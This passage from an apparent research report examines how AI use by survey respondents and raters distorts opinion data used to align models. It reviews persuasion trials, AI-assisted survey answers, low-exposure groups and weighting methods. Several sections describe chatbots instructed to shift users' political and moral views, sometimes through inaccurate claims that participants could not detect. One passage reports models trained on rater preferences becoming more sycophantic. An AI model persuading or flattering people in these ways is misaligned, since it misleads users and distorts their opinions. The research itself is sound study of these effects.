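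Estimates of how often respondents use AI to help answer surveys run from under 1% to over 80%, largely because researchers count different things on different platforms. Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They linked the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.0%. In about 55% of those, it supplied a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference. About 53% involved ratings, choices or other fixed formats, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen.

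Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They found signs of AI help with at least one written answer, such as copying and pasting, in under 10% of participants on Prolific but over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They found none among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI. These figures are rough because the groups were small and Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used AI.

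Estimates are much lower when they count only surveys that a chatbot completed outright. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarizes a preprint in which Prolific-affiliated researchers looked for such surveys and flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms. They flagged about 16% on Mechanical Turk, but the lead author thought those looked more like old-fashioned scripted bots.

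Asking respondents about AI help catches only some of it. When Sehgal and colleagues directly asked 504 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. In a second group, whose chat histories were examined, 68% had. Everyone in the second group used ChatGPT weekly, while about 63% of the wider survey did, but that difference can't account for the gap. If the weekly users in the survey behaved like those with chat histories, the survey figure would be at least 43%. An indirect method that concealed individual answers gave 14%, which was not detectably higher than the result of the direct question. Forgetting may therefore explain more of the gap than embarrassment does, especially as the workers with chat histories averaged about 1,750 submissions each.

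This fault can also distort comparisons between AI users and everyone else. Each standard-deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use roughly doubled the odds that a submission involved AI help. If chatbots' answers lean one way, they could widen or narrow the gap between heavy users and low-exposure respondents even if no one's opinion had changed. A few workers account for most AI-assisted submissions, and excluding the 5% with the most cut the overall rate from 1.0% to 0.4%.

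Some rating tools expose raters to AI output by suggesting an answer for them to confirm. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures in company reports against a value attributed to AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. Raters rejected fewer suggestions if they had to type in the right figure each time. Raters with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did, even after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity.

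Every rater in the experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much suggestions change answers compared with having none. The task also had correct answers in a table on the screen. Someone deciding which of two chatbot replies is fairer has no such table and may rely more on a suggestion, though this is conjecture. In the study Dolan describes, people who viewed AI favourably were somewhat more likely to use it, so suggestions might affect heavy users' ratings most. The simplest approach is to collect value judgments without suggestions. A developer who can't do that should at least record which ratings were made with a suggestion.

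### A short question set

Six questions would cover most of this. They should come after the opinion questions, so that thinking about AI doesn't influence those answers. *Safety Nudges* (2026) has two useful memory aids. One item offers ranges for how long someone has regularly used chatbots, from less than a month to more than two years. Another has people look over their chat history before estimating how many messages they send.

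| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Do you ever use an AI chatbot? (in Pew's exact 2026 wording) | It matches a published population share. |
| On how many of the past seven days did you use each of these systems? (a list of names, with an invitation to check chat histories) | A fixed, recent period is easier to recall than a habit. The names help people who don't think of Gemini as a chatbot, and identify users of the developer's own product. |
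| How long have you used AI regularly? (in ranges) | It separates new users from people with years of exposure, and helps to date a panel member's earlier answers. |
| In the past three months, have you used AI for news, political questions, moral or personal decisions, emotional support, writing, or other work or study? | It separates the uses most likely to affect values from coding and spreadsheets. |
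| Do you ever read AI summaries in search results? (yes, no or not sure) | It finds low-exposure people who still read AI text. |
| Did you use AI to help with any answer in this survey? (with a promise that payment doesn't depend on it) | It identifies some of the answers to remove, though pasting and timing records will catch others. |

Researchers can't learn the error rate from these answers alone, so they should also ask a few hundred respondents to share their chat or browsing histories. If a check of 200 people found 30 in the wrong group, the error rate would be 15%, give or take about 5 points. An observed gap of 18.2 points would then imply a true gap of roughly 23 to 30. Chat histories can't confirm that someone never uses AI, because a person with no account has nothing to share. To check the low-exposure group, researchers need browsing and app records, and even those miss AI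 use on a borrowed phone.

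## How low-exposure people differ from everyone else

People who use little AI are on average older, less educated and lower-income than people who use a lot, and they have a less favorable view of AI. Chatbots' answers caused few of these differences, so a gap in opinion between the two groups reflects age, schooling, work and temperament as well as AI's influence.

### Age, education and income

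Age makes the largest difference. In Pew's February 2026 survey, adults under 30 were almost three times as likely to use chatbots as those aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Use falls even more steeply with age in Eurostat's 2025 figures. Pew gives no breakdown by education, but NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) does, based on a randomly recruited American panel surveyed in November 2025.

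| Share who use AI | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest group | 66% (18–29) | 64% (16–24) |
| Oldest group | 23% (65 and over) | 7% (65–74) |
| Men | 50% | 35% |
| Women | 47% | 30% |
| Most educated | 78% (bachelor's degree or more) | 49% (high level of formal education) |
| Least educated | 50% (high school or less) | 22% (little or no formal education) |

(The US education figures are NORC's and count any personal use of AI. The other figures are Pew's and Eurostat's, which define use differently.)

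Pew also found that 70% of Asian Americans use chatbots, compared with 49% of Hispanic, 49% of Black and 46% of White adults. Asian Americans are still more likely to use them after Gottfried and colleagues account for gender, age, income and education. Two-thirds of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults.

These characteristics overlap, since people with degrees tend to earn more. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, separate them with a regression on 7,209 responses to a US Census Bureau survey. The survey asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, so some respondents counted as users may never have used it themselves. Respondents with a graduate degree were 38 percentage points more likely to report use than those with no college education. After adjusting for age, income, race and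 the other recorded characteristics, the difference was 26 points. Hispanic respondents were 12 points less likely to report use than White respondents before the same adjustment and 4 points less likely after it, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Education therefore seems to matter apart from the other characteristics, while most of the Hispanic gap reflects other differences.

Income is also associated with what people use AI for. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 1,000 American and British adults by Bassignana and colleagues, in which people of higher socioeconomic status used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while people of lower status used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. Poorer users may have less exposure overall but get a larger share of it outside work.

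The differences between the groups also depend on how much chatbot use counts as exposure. Pew's chatbot users are almost evenly split between men and women, but 27% of men and 20% of women use chatbots daily, so about 57% of daily users are men. A comparison of daily users with everyone else would therefore partly reflect ordinary differences of opinion between men and women.

In Europe, young people who don't use generative AI are much rarer in some countries than in others. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that more than four in five young people use it in Greece, Estonia and Czechia, but only around half do in Romania and Italy. A young non-user is therefore unusual in Greece but not in Romania, and a correction estimated on EU-wide data would treat the two as the same kind of person.

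The data on low-income countries are much worse. Ford and Ford cite Liu and Wang's analysis of web traffic from early 2024, which attributes less than 1% of the world's ChatGPT traffic to these countries. Traffic data don't show who the users are, but the low share suggests that non-use was normal there. If so, low-exposure people may closely resemble the population as a whole, with users being the unusual group.

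### Why people don't use AI

Most Americans who don't use chatbots have several reasons. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports how many non-users cited each of the five reasons Pew asked about: 83% cited a lack of interest, 79% concern about their personal information, 76% distrust of the answers' accuracy, 55% not knowing how to use chatbots, and 14% thinking others would judge them. These figures include both major and minor reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, and not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for 29%.

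Eurostat instead asked for the main reason. Among non-users, 64% saw no need for the tools, 14% weren't sure how to use them, 9% didn't know they existed and 7% cited privacy or security concerns. Many non-users probably have privacy worries but wouldn't use AI even without them. That is a more likely explanation for the low privacy figure than Europeans caring so much less about privacy than Americans do.

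Non-users include people who refuse to use AI, people who have no interest in it, people who lack the access or skill to use it, and people whose employer or school forbids it. These groups don't all differ from users in the same ways.

Ford and Ford found that 32% of non-users who gave a definite answer had actively opted out of AI. Including the 583 non-users who gave no definite answer lowers the share to about a quarter. Women were 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have opted out, and Asian non-users were 35 points less likely than White ones. Opting out was almost unrelated to income and education, and to age among people under 70, so weighting a sample by age and education would do little to correct the share who opted out. Of all non-users, those who opted out probably have the opinions that differ most from users', because an opinion is often what keeps them away from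 AI. The Census Bureau didn't ask for their reasons, but someone who rejects chatbots over privacy may well have firm views on surveillance or the power of big companies.

People with no interest in AI are probably the largest group. Some are retired or do work that a chatbot can't help with. They may otherwise be quite similar to users, though there is little evidence either way.

People who don't use AI because they lack access or skill tend to be older and have lower incomes. In Pew's data, 30% of adults aged 65 and over had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 5% of those under 30. The figure was 20% for lower-income adults and 4% for upper-income adults. Because age and income predict this kind of non-use so well, ordinary demographic weights should correct for much of it.

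Non-users whose employer or school bans AI may be the most like users, since they didn't make the decision themselves. Ford and Ford cite a survey of 100,000 Danish workers in which Humlum and Vestergaard found that employers' restrictions and the need for training were the main barriers among non-users. Pew's five reasons don't include a ban, so there is no matching American figure, and surveys of adults leave out most school pupils. Workers under a ban can still use a chatbot at home. Employers that forbid AI may also hire particular kinds of people, so these workers are not a perfect match for users.

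A survey can distinguish the four groups by asking low-exposure respondents for the main reason they have had little exposure to AI. Without that question, researchers could not tell whether two samples with identical ages and incomes contained very different numbers of refusers.

### Politics, religion, trust and personality

Demographic weights can correct opinion data only to the extent that demographics explain the opinions. There is little evidence on the more important question of whether AI users and non-users of the same age and education hold different values.

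American chatbot users and non-users have similar party affiliations. Pew found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Democrats use AI more at work, but differences in education and jobs account for the gap. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) analysed Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week. Adjusting for education reduced the gap to 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Among people with similar demographics, occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to be frequent users.

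The same data can therefore show a Democratic lead, no difference or a Republican lead, depending on the groups compared. A sample with too many people who use AI at work will probably lean Democratic, but weighting it by education should remove most of that lean. Party is a coarse measure, though, because two groups with the same share of Republicans can still disagree about immigration or abortion. Published comparisons of users and non-users on such questions are hard to find.

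*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that those who prayed and attended religious services more often also reported asking chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in two separate studies, and the link remained after controlling for age, education, income and political orientation. A general habit of seeking moral advice explained most of it, since the more religious participants also consulted a range of human, non-religious sources more often. People who never ask a chatbot for moral advice may therefore seldom ask anyone for it.

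Zheng and colleagues' results can't show whether non-users as a whole are more or less religious, because the study measured moral advice rather than AI use in general and recruited through Prolific, whose participants choose to join. *God or the Machine?* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,021 Chileans on religiosity and anxiety about AI, but anxiety doesn't reliably identify non-users, since many anxious people still use AI.

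Evidence on trust in institutions comes mainly from questions about AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports an online poll that asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% chose an AI company's chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress. Among the whole public, the figures were 26% and 34%. Support for Congress was the same in both groups, though the network calls the result an inversion of the public's view. Heavy users were less often unsure (22% against 40%), and their support for chief executives was higher by the same 18 points. The published figures have no demographic controls and don't cover trust in courts, the police or the press.

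No study seems to have directly compared the moral values of AI users and non-users, and research on personality mostly covers students or people who already use AI. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the students with the most AI browsing in McKinley and colleagues' data scored much higher than other students on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The pattern was less clear in the general public. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* reports that more neurotic medical students in China used AI slightly less often, after adjustment, and that none of the other four standard personality traits predicted how often students used it. Petrova (2026), in *Highly conscientious people might hesitate to use generative AI models*, describes a Chinese survey in which extraverts used ChatGPT more, but all 784 participants had already tried it.

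Larger samples from Prolific don't fill these gaps because they contain few non-users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 897 users of generative AI and 63 non-users on Prolific. Only 7% of its participants aged 65 and over were non-users, compared with 77% in Pew's survey, so its few older non-users may also be atypical.

### Differences that AI did not cause

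Most of these differences would exist even if AI had never appeared. Today's non-users would still be older, less educated and poorer than today's users. Their religious habits and personalities would probably differ from users' much as they do now, and some of them would still distrust large technology companies. These differences can affect people's opinions on questions unrelated to AI.

Suppose opinion on some question depends only on age, and AI has had no effect on it. Agreement is 40% among adults under 30, 50% among those aged 30 to 49, 60% among those aged 50 to 64 and 70% among those 65 and over. Given Pew's rates of chatbot use and the approximate ages of American adults, 51% of users and 58% of non-users would agree. People 65 and over make up about 35% of non-users but only 11% of users. A researcher who used non-users' opinions to estimate what users thought before AI would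 conclude that chatbots had lowered agreement by 7 points.

Weighting the non-users to match the users' ages would remove this gap, but only because the gap in this example has a single cause and the survey recorded it. A lifelong distrust of big companies could keep someone away from chatbots and also affect their views on taxes, and few surveys ask about it. Such differences, known as unmeasured confounding, remain after demographic weighting.

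Attitudes to AI itself are harder to classify, because they could be a cause or a result of using it. NORC found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives trust its information at least somewhat, compared with 20% of those who never use it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. But the figures would look the same if people who already distrusted AI had avoided it, and three-quarters of Pew's non-users give distrust as a reason for not using it.

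Statistical controls don't resolve this. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analyses an August 2024 survey of US adults in which users expected more good from AI than non-users did. After adjustment for demographics and political ideology, users still had about 1.7 times the odds of non-users of giving a more positive answer. The paper acknowledges that either explanation fits. More use doesn't always go with more enthusiasm. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most, yet 48% expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over.

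To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what people thought before they used AI. Pew has recruited people to its panel since 2014, so some members may have answered questions about politics and religion years before ChatGPT came out. Researchers could compare the old answers of members who later started using chatbots with those of members who didn't, which would show how the groups differed beforehand. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

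### A group that changes as adoption spreads

The low-exposure group is shrinking, and the people who leave it are not a random selection. In NORC's surveys, the share of Americans who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Over the same seven months, use rose by 19 points among people with a bachelor's degree and by 11 points among people with no more than a high school education. If about 35% of adults have a degree, graduates made up 28% of never-users in April and 21% in November. (These are rough figures, since each survey had only 1,100 to 1,250 respondents.)

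That is enough to change a comparison of opinions even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else agree with a statement, whether or not they use AI. Users would then be 2.8 points more likely to agree than never-users in April, and 4.6 points more likely in November. If a researcher knew that AI's influence hadn't caused the April gap and subtracted the same 2.8 points in November, the remaining 1.8 points would look like a new effect of AI.

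Other differences have narrowed. Pew found that men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024 but found no meaningful gap in 2026, although a change in the question's wording may have contributed. NORC still found a 9-point gap in November 2025. Adults in their thirties and forties have caught up with those under 30. Weights that relied heavily on gender in 2024 could now be correcting for a difference that has mostly disappeared.

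The mix of reasons for not using AI will probably change as well. Among Pew's non-users, 67% think they are unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who say they are not at all likely to. Another 21% are at least somewhat likely to start, and 12% aren't sure. If only that 21% took up chatbots, the "not at all likely" group would rise from 40% to 51% of the remaining non-users. More of those non-users would then be refusers, whose opinions may differ most from users'. If employers lifted their bans, the non-users would also lose some of the people who most resemble users.

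People may also start using AI sooner than they expect. Most of the returning PRISM raters who had never used a language model in 2023 had tried one by 2025.

Researchers therefore need to estimate the differences again for each survey, and this gets harder as more people use AI. When half the population doesn't use AI, researchers can usually find a non-user who resembles a given user in age, education and job. If that share fell to 5%, a survey of 1,000 people would include about 50 non-users, and perhaps none would be a 35-year-old graduate with an office job.

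## Finding out whether AI use moves opinions, and how far

Researchers can't measure how far AI has moved opinions by comparing AI users with non-users, because the two groups would have differed anyway. Experiments avoid this problem by randomising who talks to a chatbot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later gap between them is the chatbot's effect. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers told the AI to push people towards a position. A correction has to remove the effect of ordinary use, in which chatbots don't normally have such instructions.

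### Chatbots instructed to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, then rated it again. The model argued for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. Average agreement ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have moved it by an estimated 15.9 points. Even reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points.

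A month later, only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the average conversation's effect fades at the same rate, a shift of 3 to 4 points would remain after a month.

A second set of trials followed people for longer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. On ten UK policy questions, conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes moved opinion by about 14 points with an AI and about 8 points with an elite debater. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

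An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But about six-sevenths of the effect had faded, so a survey taken most of a year after a single persuasive conversation would detect very little of it.

The AI persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12, and its effect dropped by 4 points. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants largely couldn't tell them apart. A developer who wants to keep what people learned from AI and remove only the misleading part can't tell from the size of an opinion shift whether people had learned something or been misled.

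Researchers have studied moral judgments far less. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for strictness if it was below.

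Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 participants who also had low ratings for it to raise, those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the neutral scenarios barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later changes were not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that it lasted. The design is also prone to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be less extreme the second time. The stable average for the neutral scenarios can't rule this out, because those scenarios mixed high and low first ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Even so, one study of this size can't establish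 how far chatbots move moral views in general.

### Suggestions that appear while people write

A writing assistant can influence people who never asked for its opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant changed both what they wrote and how they answered an attitude survey afterwards.

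Two later experiments extended this to the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), recruited 2,582 participants across the two and had some of them write short essays with biased autocomplete. If a person typed "In my view", the autocomplete might finish the sentence with an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional. Participants who saw such suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position afterward, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote without them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and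 balanced.

A shift of almost half a point is roughly 12% of the length of that scale, about as large as the effect of a persuasive conversation. But the attitude questions came after the writing task, and the shift may have faded, as the chatbots' effects did. The shift matters most when respondents use an assistant to write their survey answers, because it has had no time to fade.

Evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before or after they wrote, and the warnings didn't reduce the effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a persuasive conversation gave some protection. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT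 about an economic misconception they held. Telling them specifically that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception.

Trust in AI therefore affects how far it shifts a person's opinions. Applying the same correction to every user would overcorrect sceptics' opinions and undercorrect those of people who trust AI.

### Ordinary use

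People mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics, and when they do ask about politics, the chatbot has no assigned position to argue for. The experiments also compare AI with a conversation about something else. A person who couldn't ask a chatbot about rent control might search the web instead and reach the same opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's real effect depends on what it replaces, and cite research by Luettgau and colleagues in which conversational AI increased political knowledge about as effectively as searching the internet. Estimating no-direct-use opinion requires comparing AI with what people would have used instead, so the persuasion trials probably overstate the correction needed.

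Chatbots can influence people without being instructed to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Yousefi and Madsen on how chatbots without such instructions shape political attitudes. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covers 4,088 conversations in which people discussed policy questions with a model for an average of ten minutes. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. This figure doesn't measure the net shift in opinion, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The average changes were correlated with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public learn about an issue and debate it before answering, so some of the influence may resemble ordinary learning and discussion.

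The ideal experiment would give one random group ordinary access to a chatbot for weeks or months, keep another group away from it, and then survey both. A 28-day study carried out with OpenAI partly matches this design. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

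| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change in choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | −5.6 points |

Everybody in this study used ChatGPT, so the rise from 25.4% to 31.9% could partly reflect other events that month. The differences between the topic groups are better evidence because the researchers assigned the topics at random. However, not all of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the study, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. After adjustment for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and just over twice as high in the group with a free choice of topic.

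The non-personal group hardly changed despite a month of daily use. This supports asking respondents what they use AI for, because frequency alone would put all three groups in the same category. But the outcome was whether people would confide in an AI, which AI use is more likely to change than a view on immigration.

### The PRISM raters two years later

PRISM-X followed people for much longer, in their ordinary lives. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 raters after two years and found that daily use of language models had risen sixfold and nearly all the raters had now used one. Three-quarters used language models more often than before, and 4.0% used them less. The share who called themselves very familiar with the technology had nearly doubled, to 49.4%.

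Most raters (92.0%) stood by their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, which suggests that experience did not greatly change what people want from AI. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to pick out the specific wishes in the old and edited statements, and sorted them into themes. Only the desire for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

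The edits were perhaps less trivial than the 92.0% figure makes them look. Just under half the raters changed their text, by an average of 121 characters. That is about a sentence, and the originals were only two to five sentences long, though Kirk and colleagues call the change small.

About two-thirds of the original raters did not take part in the study, which limits what it can establish. Those who did were slightly older than the full group but otherwise similar on most recorded characteristics. Still, raters who had been disappointed by AI may have been less willing to return, and that would not be visible in the demographic figures.

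There was also no unexposed comparison group, because so few returning raters had never used a language model. We therefore can't tell how the statements would have changed over two years of AI news without personal use. Use might have had no effect, or it might have cancelled out some other influence. Comparing raters whose use rose with those whose use didn't would be informative, though panel studies also require causal assumptions.

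The method also tended to make opinions look stable, since people readily agree with their own words. Asking the raters to write a new statement before showing them their old one would have been a harder test.

PRISM-X gives developers some reason to leave most preferences about AI behaviour uncorrected, but it can't justify doing the same for moral and political opinions, because the statements were only about AI.

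### Changes that an average can hide

Training a model to match a distribution of answers requires the correct share of people giving each answer, and AI can change those shares without changing the average. In a hypothetical example, people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and AI influence changes their answers in one of three ways.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
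|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Narrowed | 5% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Split | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | 3.0 |
| Shifted | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 3.5 |

Comparing averages would detect only the shift. Restoring the original distribution would require changing 15% of the shifted answers, compared with 30% of the narrowed ones and 40% of the split ones. A developer who checked only the average would therefore train the model on the two larger errors.

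In the moral judgment experiment, the chatbot narrowed the range of ratings by arguing each one towards the middle. Among the 26 participants who had both high and low first ratings, the gap between the two fell from 4.3 points to 2.3 two weeks later, while the midpoint rose by only about half a point. Opinions can also narrow when a model pushes in one direction. In the 2025 political trials, people who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole, so opponents moved closer to supporters.

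AI conversations can also bring political camps together. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that either confirmed or contradicted their expectations of the two parties. The conversations that contradicted their expectations reduced polarization. The closest evidence of narrowing in actual use is the loss of diversity in WildChat messages after model updates, but the cause of that loss is uncertain.

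There is weaker evidence that AI splits opinion. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same facts, but one framed them to favour a cut, one to favour an increase, and one neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But a third of conservatives hardened their original positions after talking to the chatbot that favoured a cut, as did over half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured an increase.

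These subgroups were small, and about a third of the people recruited are missing from the analysis. Wise and colleagues note that large replications have rarely found such a backfire when people receive factual corrections. The bigger persuasion trials found the opposite effect. In the 2026 trials, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

Ordinary chatbots could also split opinion by agreeing with everybody. When Kirk and colleagues trained models on PRISM ratings, the models became more sycophantic (more prone to flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them), and the returning raters preferred more sycophantic replies. A chatbot that tells both supporters and opponents of a policy that they are right could make each side more certain. The persuasion trials can't detect this effect because their chatbots argued for a fixed position. A trial of ordinary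 use should therefore compare the full distribution of answers in each group, including the extremes.

### How large a correction the evidence supports

A rough calculation turns these results into a correction. The average shift among AI users is approximately

shift = s × r × b

where s is the share of users who have discussed the topic with AI, r is the effect that remains when they answer the survey, and b is how one-sided the conversations were overall. If b is 1, they all pushed the same way, and if b is 0, the pushes cancelled out.

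For public policy, the trials suggest an r of 2 to 4 points for someone who had one persuasive conversation between one and ten months ago. Pew's figures give a rough s of 27%, since 13% of American adults get news from chatbots and 49% use them, which means about 27% of users get news this way. If all of them had been pushed in the same direction on the same question, the average shift among users would be 0.5 to 1.1 points. Real conversations are less one-sided and cover many topics, so the average shift could realistically be as low as zero.

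The same calculation gives a higher but much less certain range for moral judgments. In the Hong Kong study, judgments had shifted by 6% to 19% of the scale after two weeks, after subtracting the change in the neutral scenarios. About a fifth of American chatbot users seek emotional support or advice from chatbots. For opinions about relying on AI, the month-long study suggests a shift of 5 to 10 points among regular users, who are about two-thirds of all users.

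| Type of question | Users who discussed it with AI | All users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2 to 4 points | 0 to 1 point | Very large trials, but of AI instructed to persuade |
| Moral judgments | 6 to 19 points | 0 to 4 points | One trial with 53 people and an instructed chatbot |
| Whether to confide in AI | 5 to 10 points | 3 to 7 points | One month-long trial with no group that went without AI |
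| Other preferences about how AI should behave | Not measured separately | Close to 0 | PRISM-X, which had no comparison group |

(The first two rows are shifts in average answers on a 100-point scale. The third is a change in the share of people who would choose AI.)

False beliefs are a special case. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, AI caused a large, lasting drop in conspiracy beliefs, which few developers would want to undo.

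Repeated conversations could make the policy range too low. If ten conversations each shifted opinion by a lasting 2 points and the effects added up, the total would be 20. That is unlikely, since later conversations would repeat earlier arguments and opinions can only shift so far, but Hackenburg and colleagues list it as an open question. A developer whose chatbot consistently leans one way on an issue should try a larger correction for that issue.

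The average answer and the share of people who agree can shift by different amounts. If 20% of people sit just below the midpoint of a scale, a small shift can move all of them to the agreeing side. Developers should therefore correct answers on the full scale before counting how many people agree.

In the invented population where half the people used AI, direct use raised agreement among users by 10 points, and removing that effect lowered overall agreement from 57% to 52%. If the effect were a more realistic 1 point, removing it would lower overall agreement by only half a point, well below the sampling error of about 3 points in either direction for a survey of 1,000 people. For most policy questions, a developer can reasonably set the correction for influence to zero, check that a 1-point correction makes no practical difference, and concentrate on getting the mix of respondents right.

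## Oversampling low-exposure people and weighting by exposure

To get the mix of respondents right, researchers recruit in a way that doesn't favour AI users and ask each recruit a short question about AI use. If a random draw would include too few low-exposure people, they interview extra ones. They then weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. A developer that buys answers from an online platform doesn't recruit this way, and weighting can only partly make up for that.

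### Recruiting by post and telephone

Paid online platforms, where developers find many of their raters, have few non-users. In *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) surveyed 500 Americans on Prolific in September 2025 and found that fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. They compare this with the 66% of Americans who had never used ChatGPT that June. Some of the 66% must have used a different chatbot, so the comparison overstates the gap a little, but that can't explain a difference of more than 60 points.

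As Gottfried and colleagues describe, Pew recruits for its American Trends Panel by mailing a letter and an advance reward to randomly chosen households on a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, it invites the adult with the next birthday. An address list includes people who are hardly ever online, and the birthday rule keeps the household's keenest computer user from simply volunteering. For the February 2026 survey, Pew interviewed 189 of the 5,119 respondents by telephone and paid more to people from harder-to-reach groups. Telephone interviews are especially useful for measuring AI exposure because someone who can't or won't fill in a web form probably doesn't use a chatbot much either.

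Recruiting this way is slow and expensive, but it produces better data. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compares three panels recruited at random with three opt-in samples, made up of people who had signed up for surveys themselves. Pew checked all six, each with about 5,000 US adults, against government statistics on subjects such as voting and health. The error was high on 51% of comparisons for the opt-in samples and 11% for the random panels. Pew runs a random panel itself, so it has an interest in the result, but it didn't produce the government figures.

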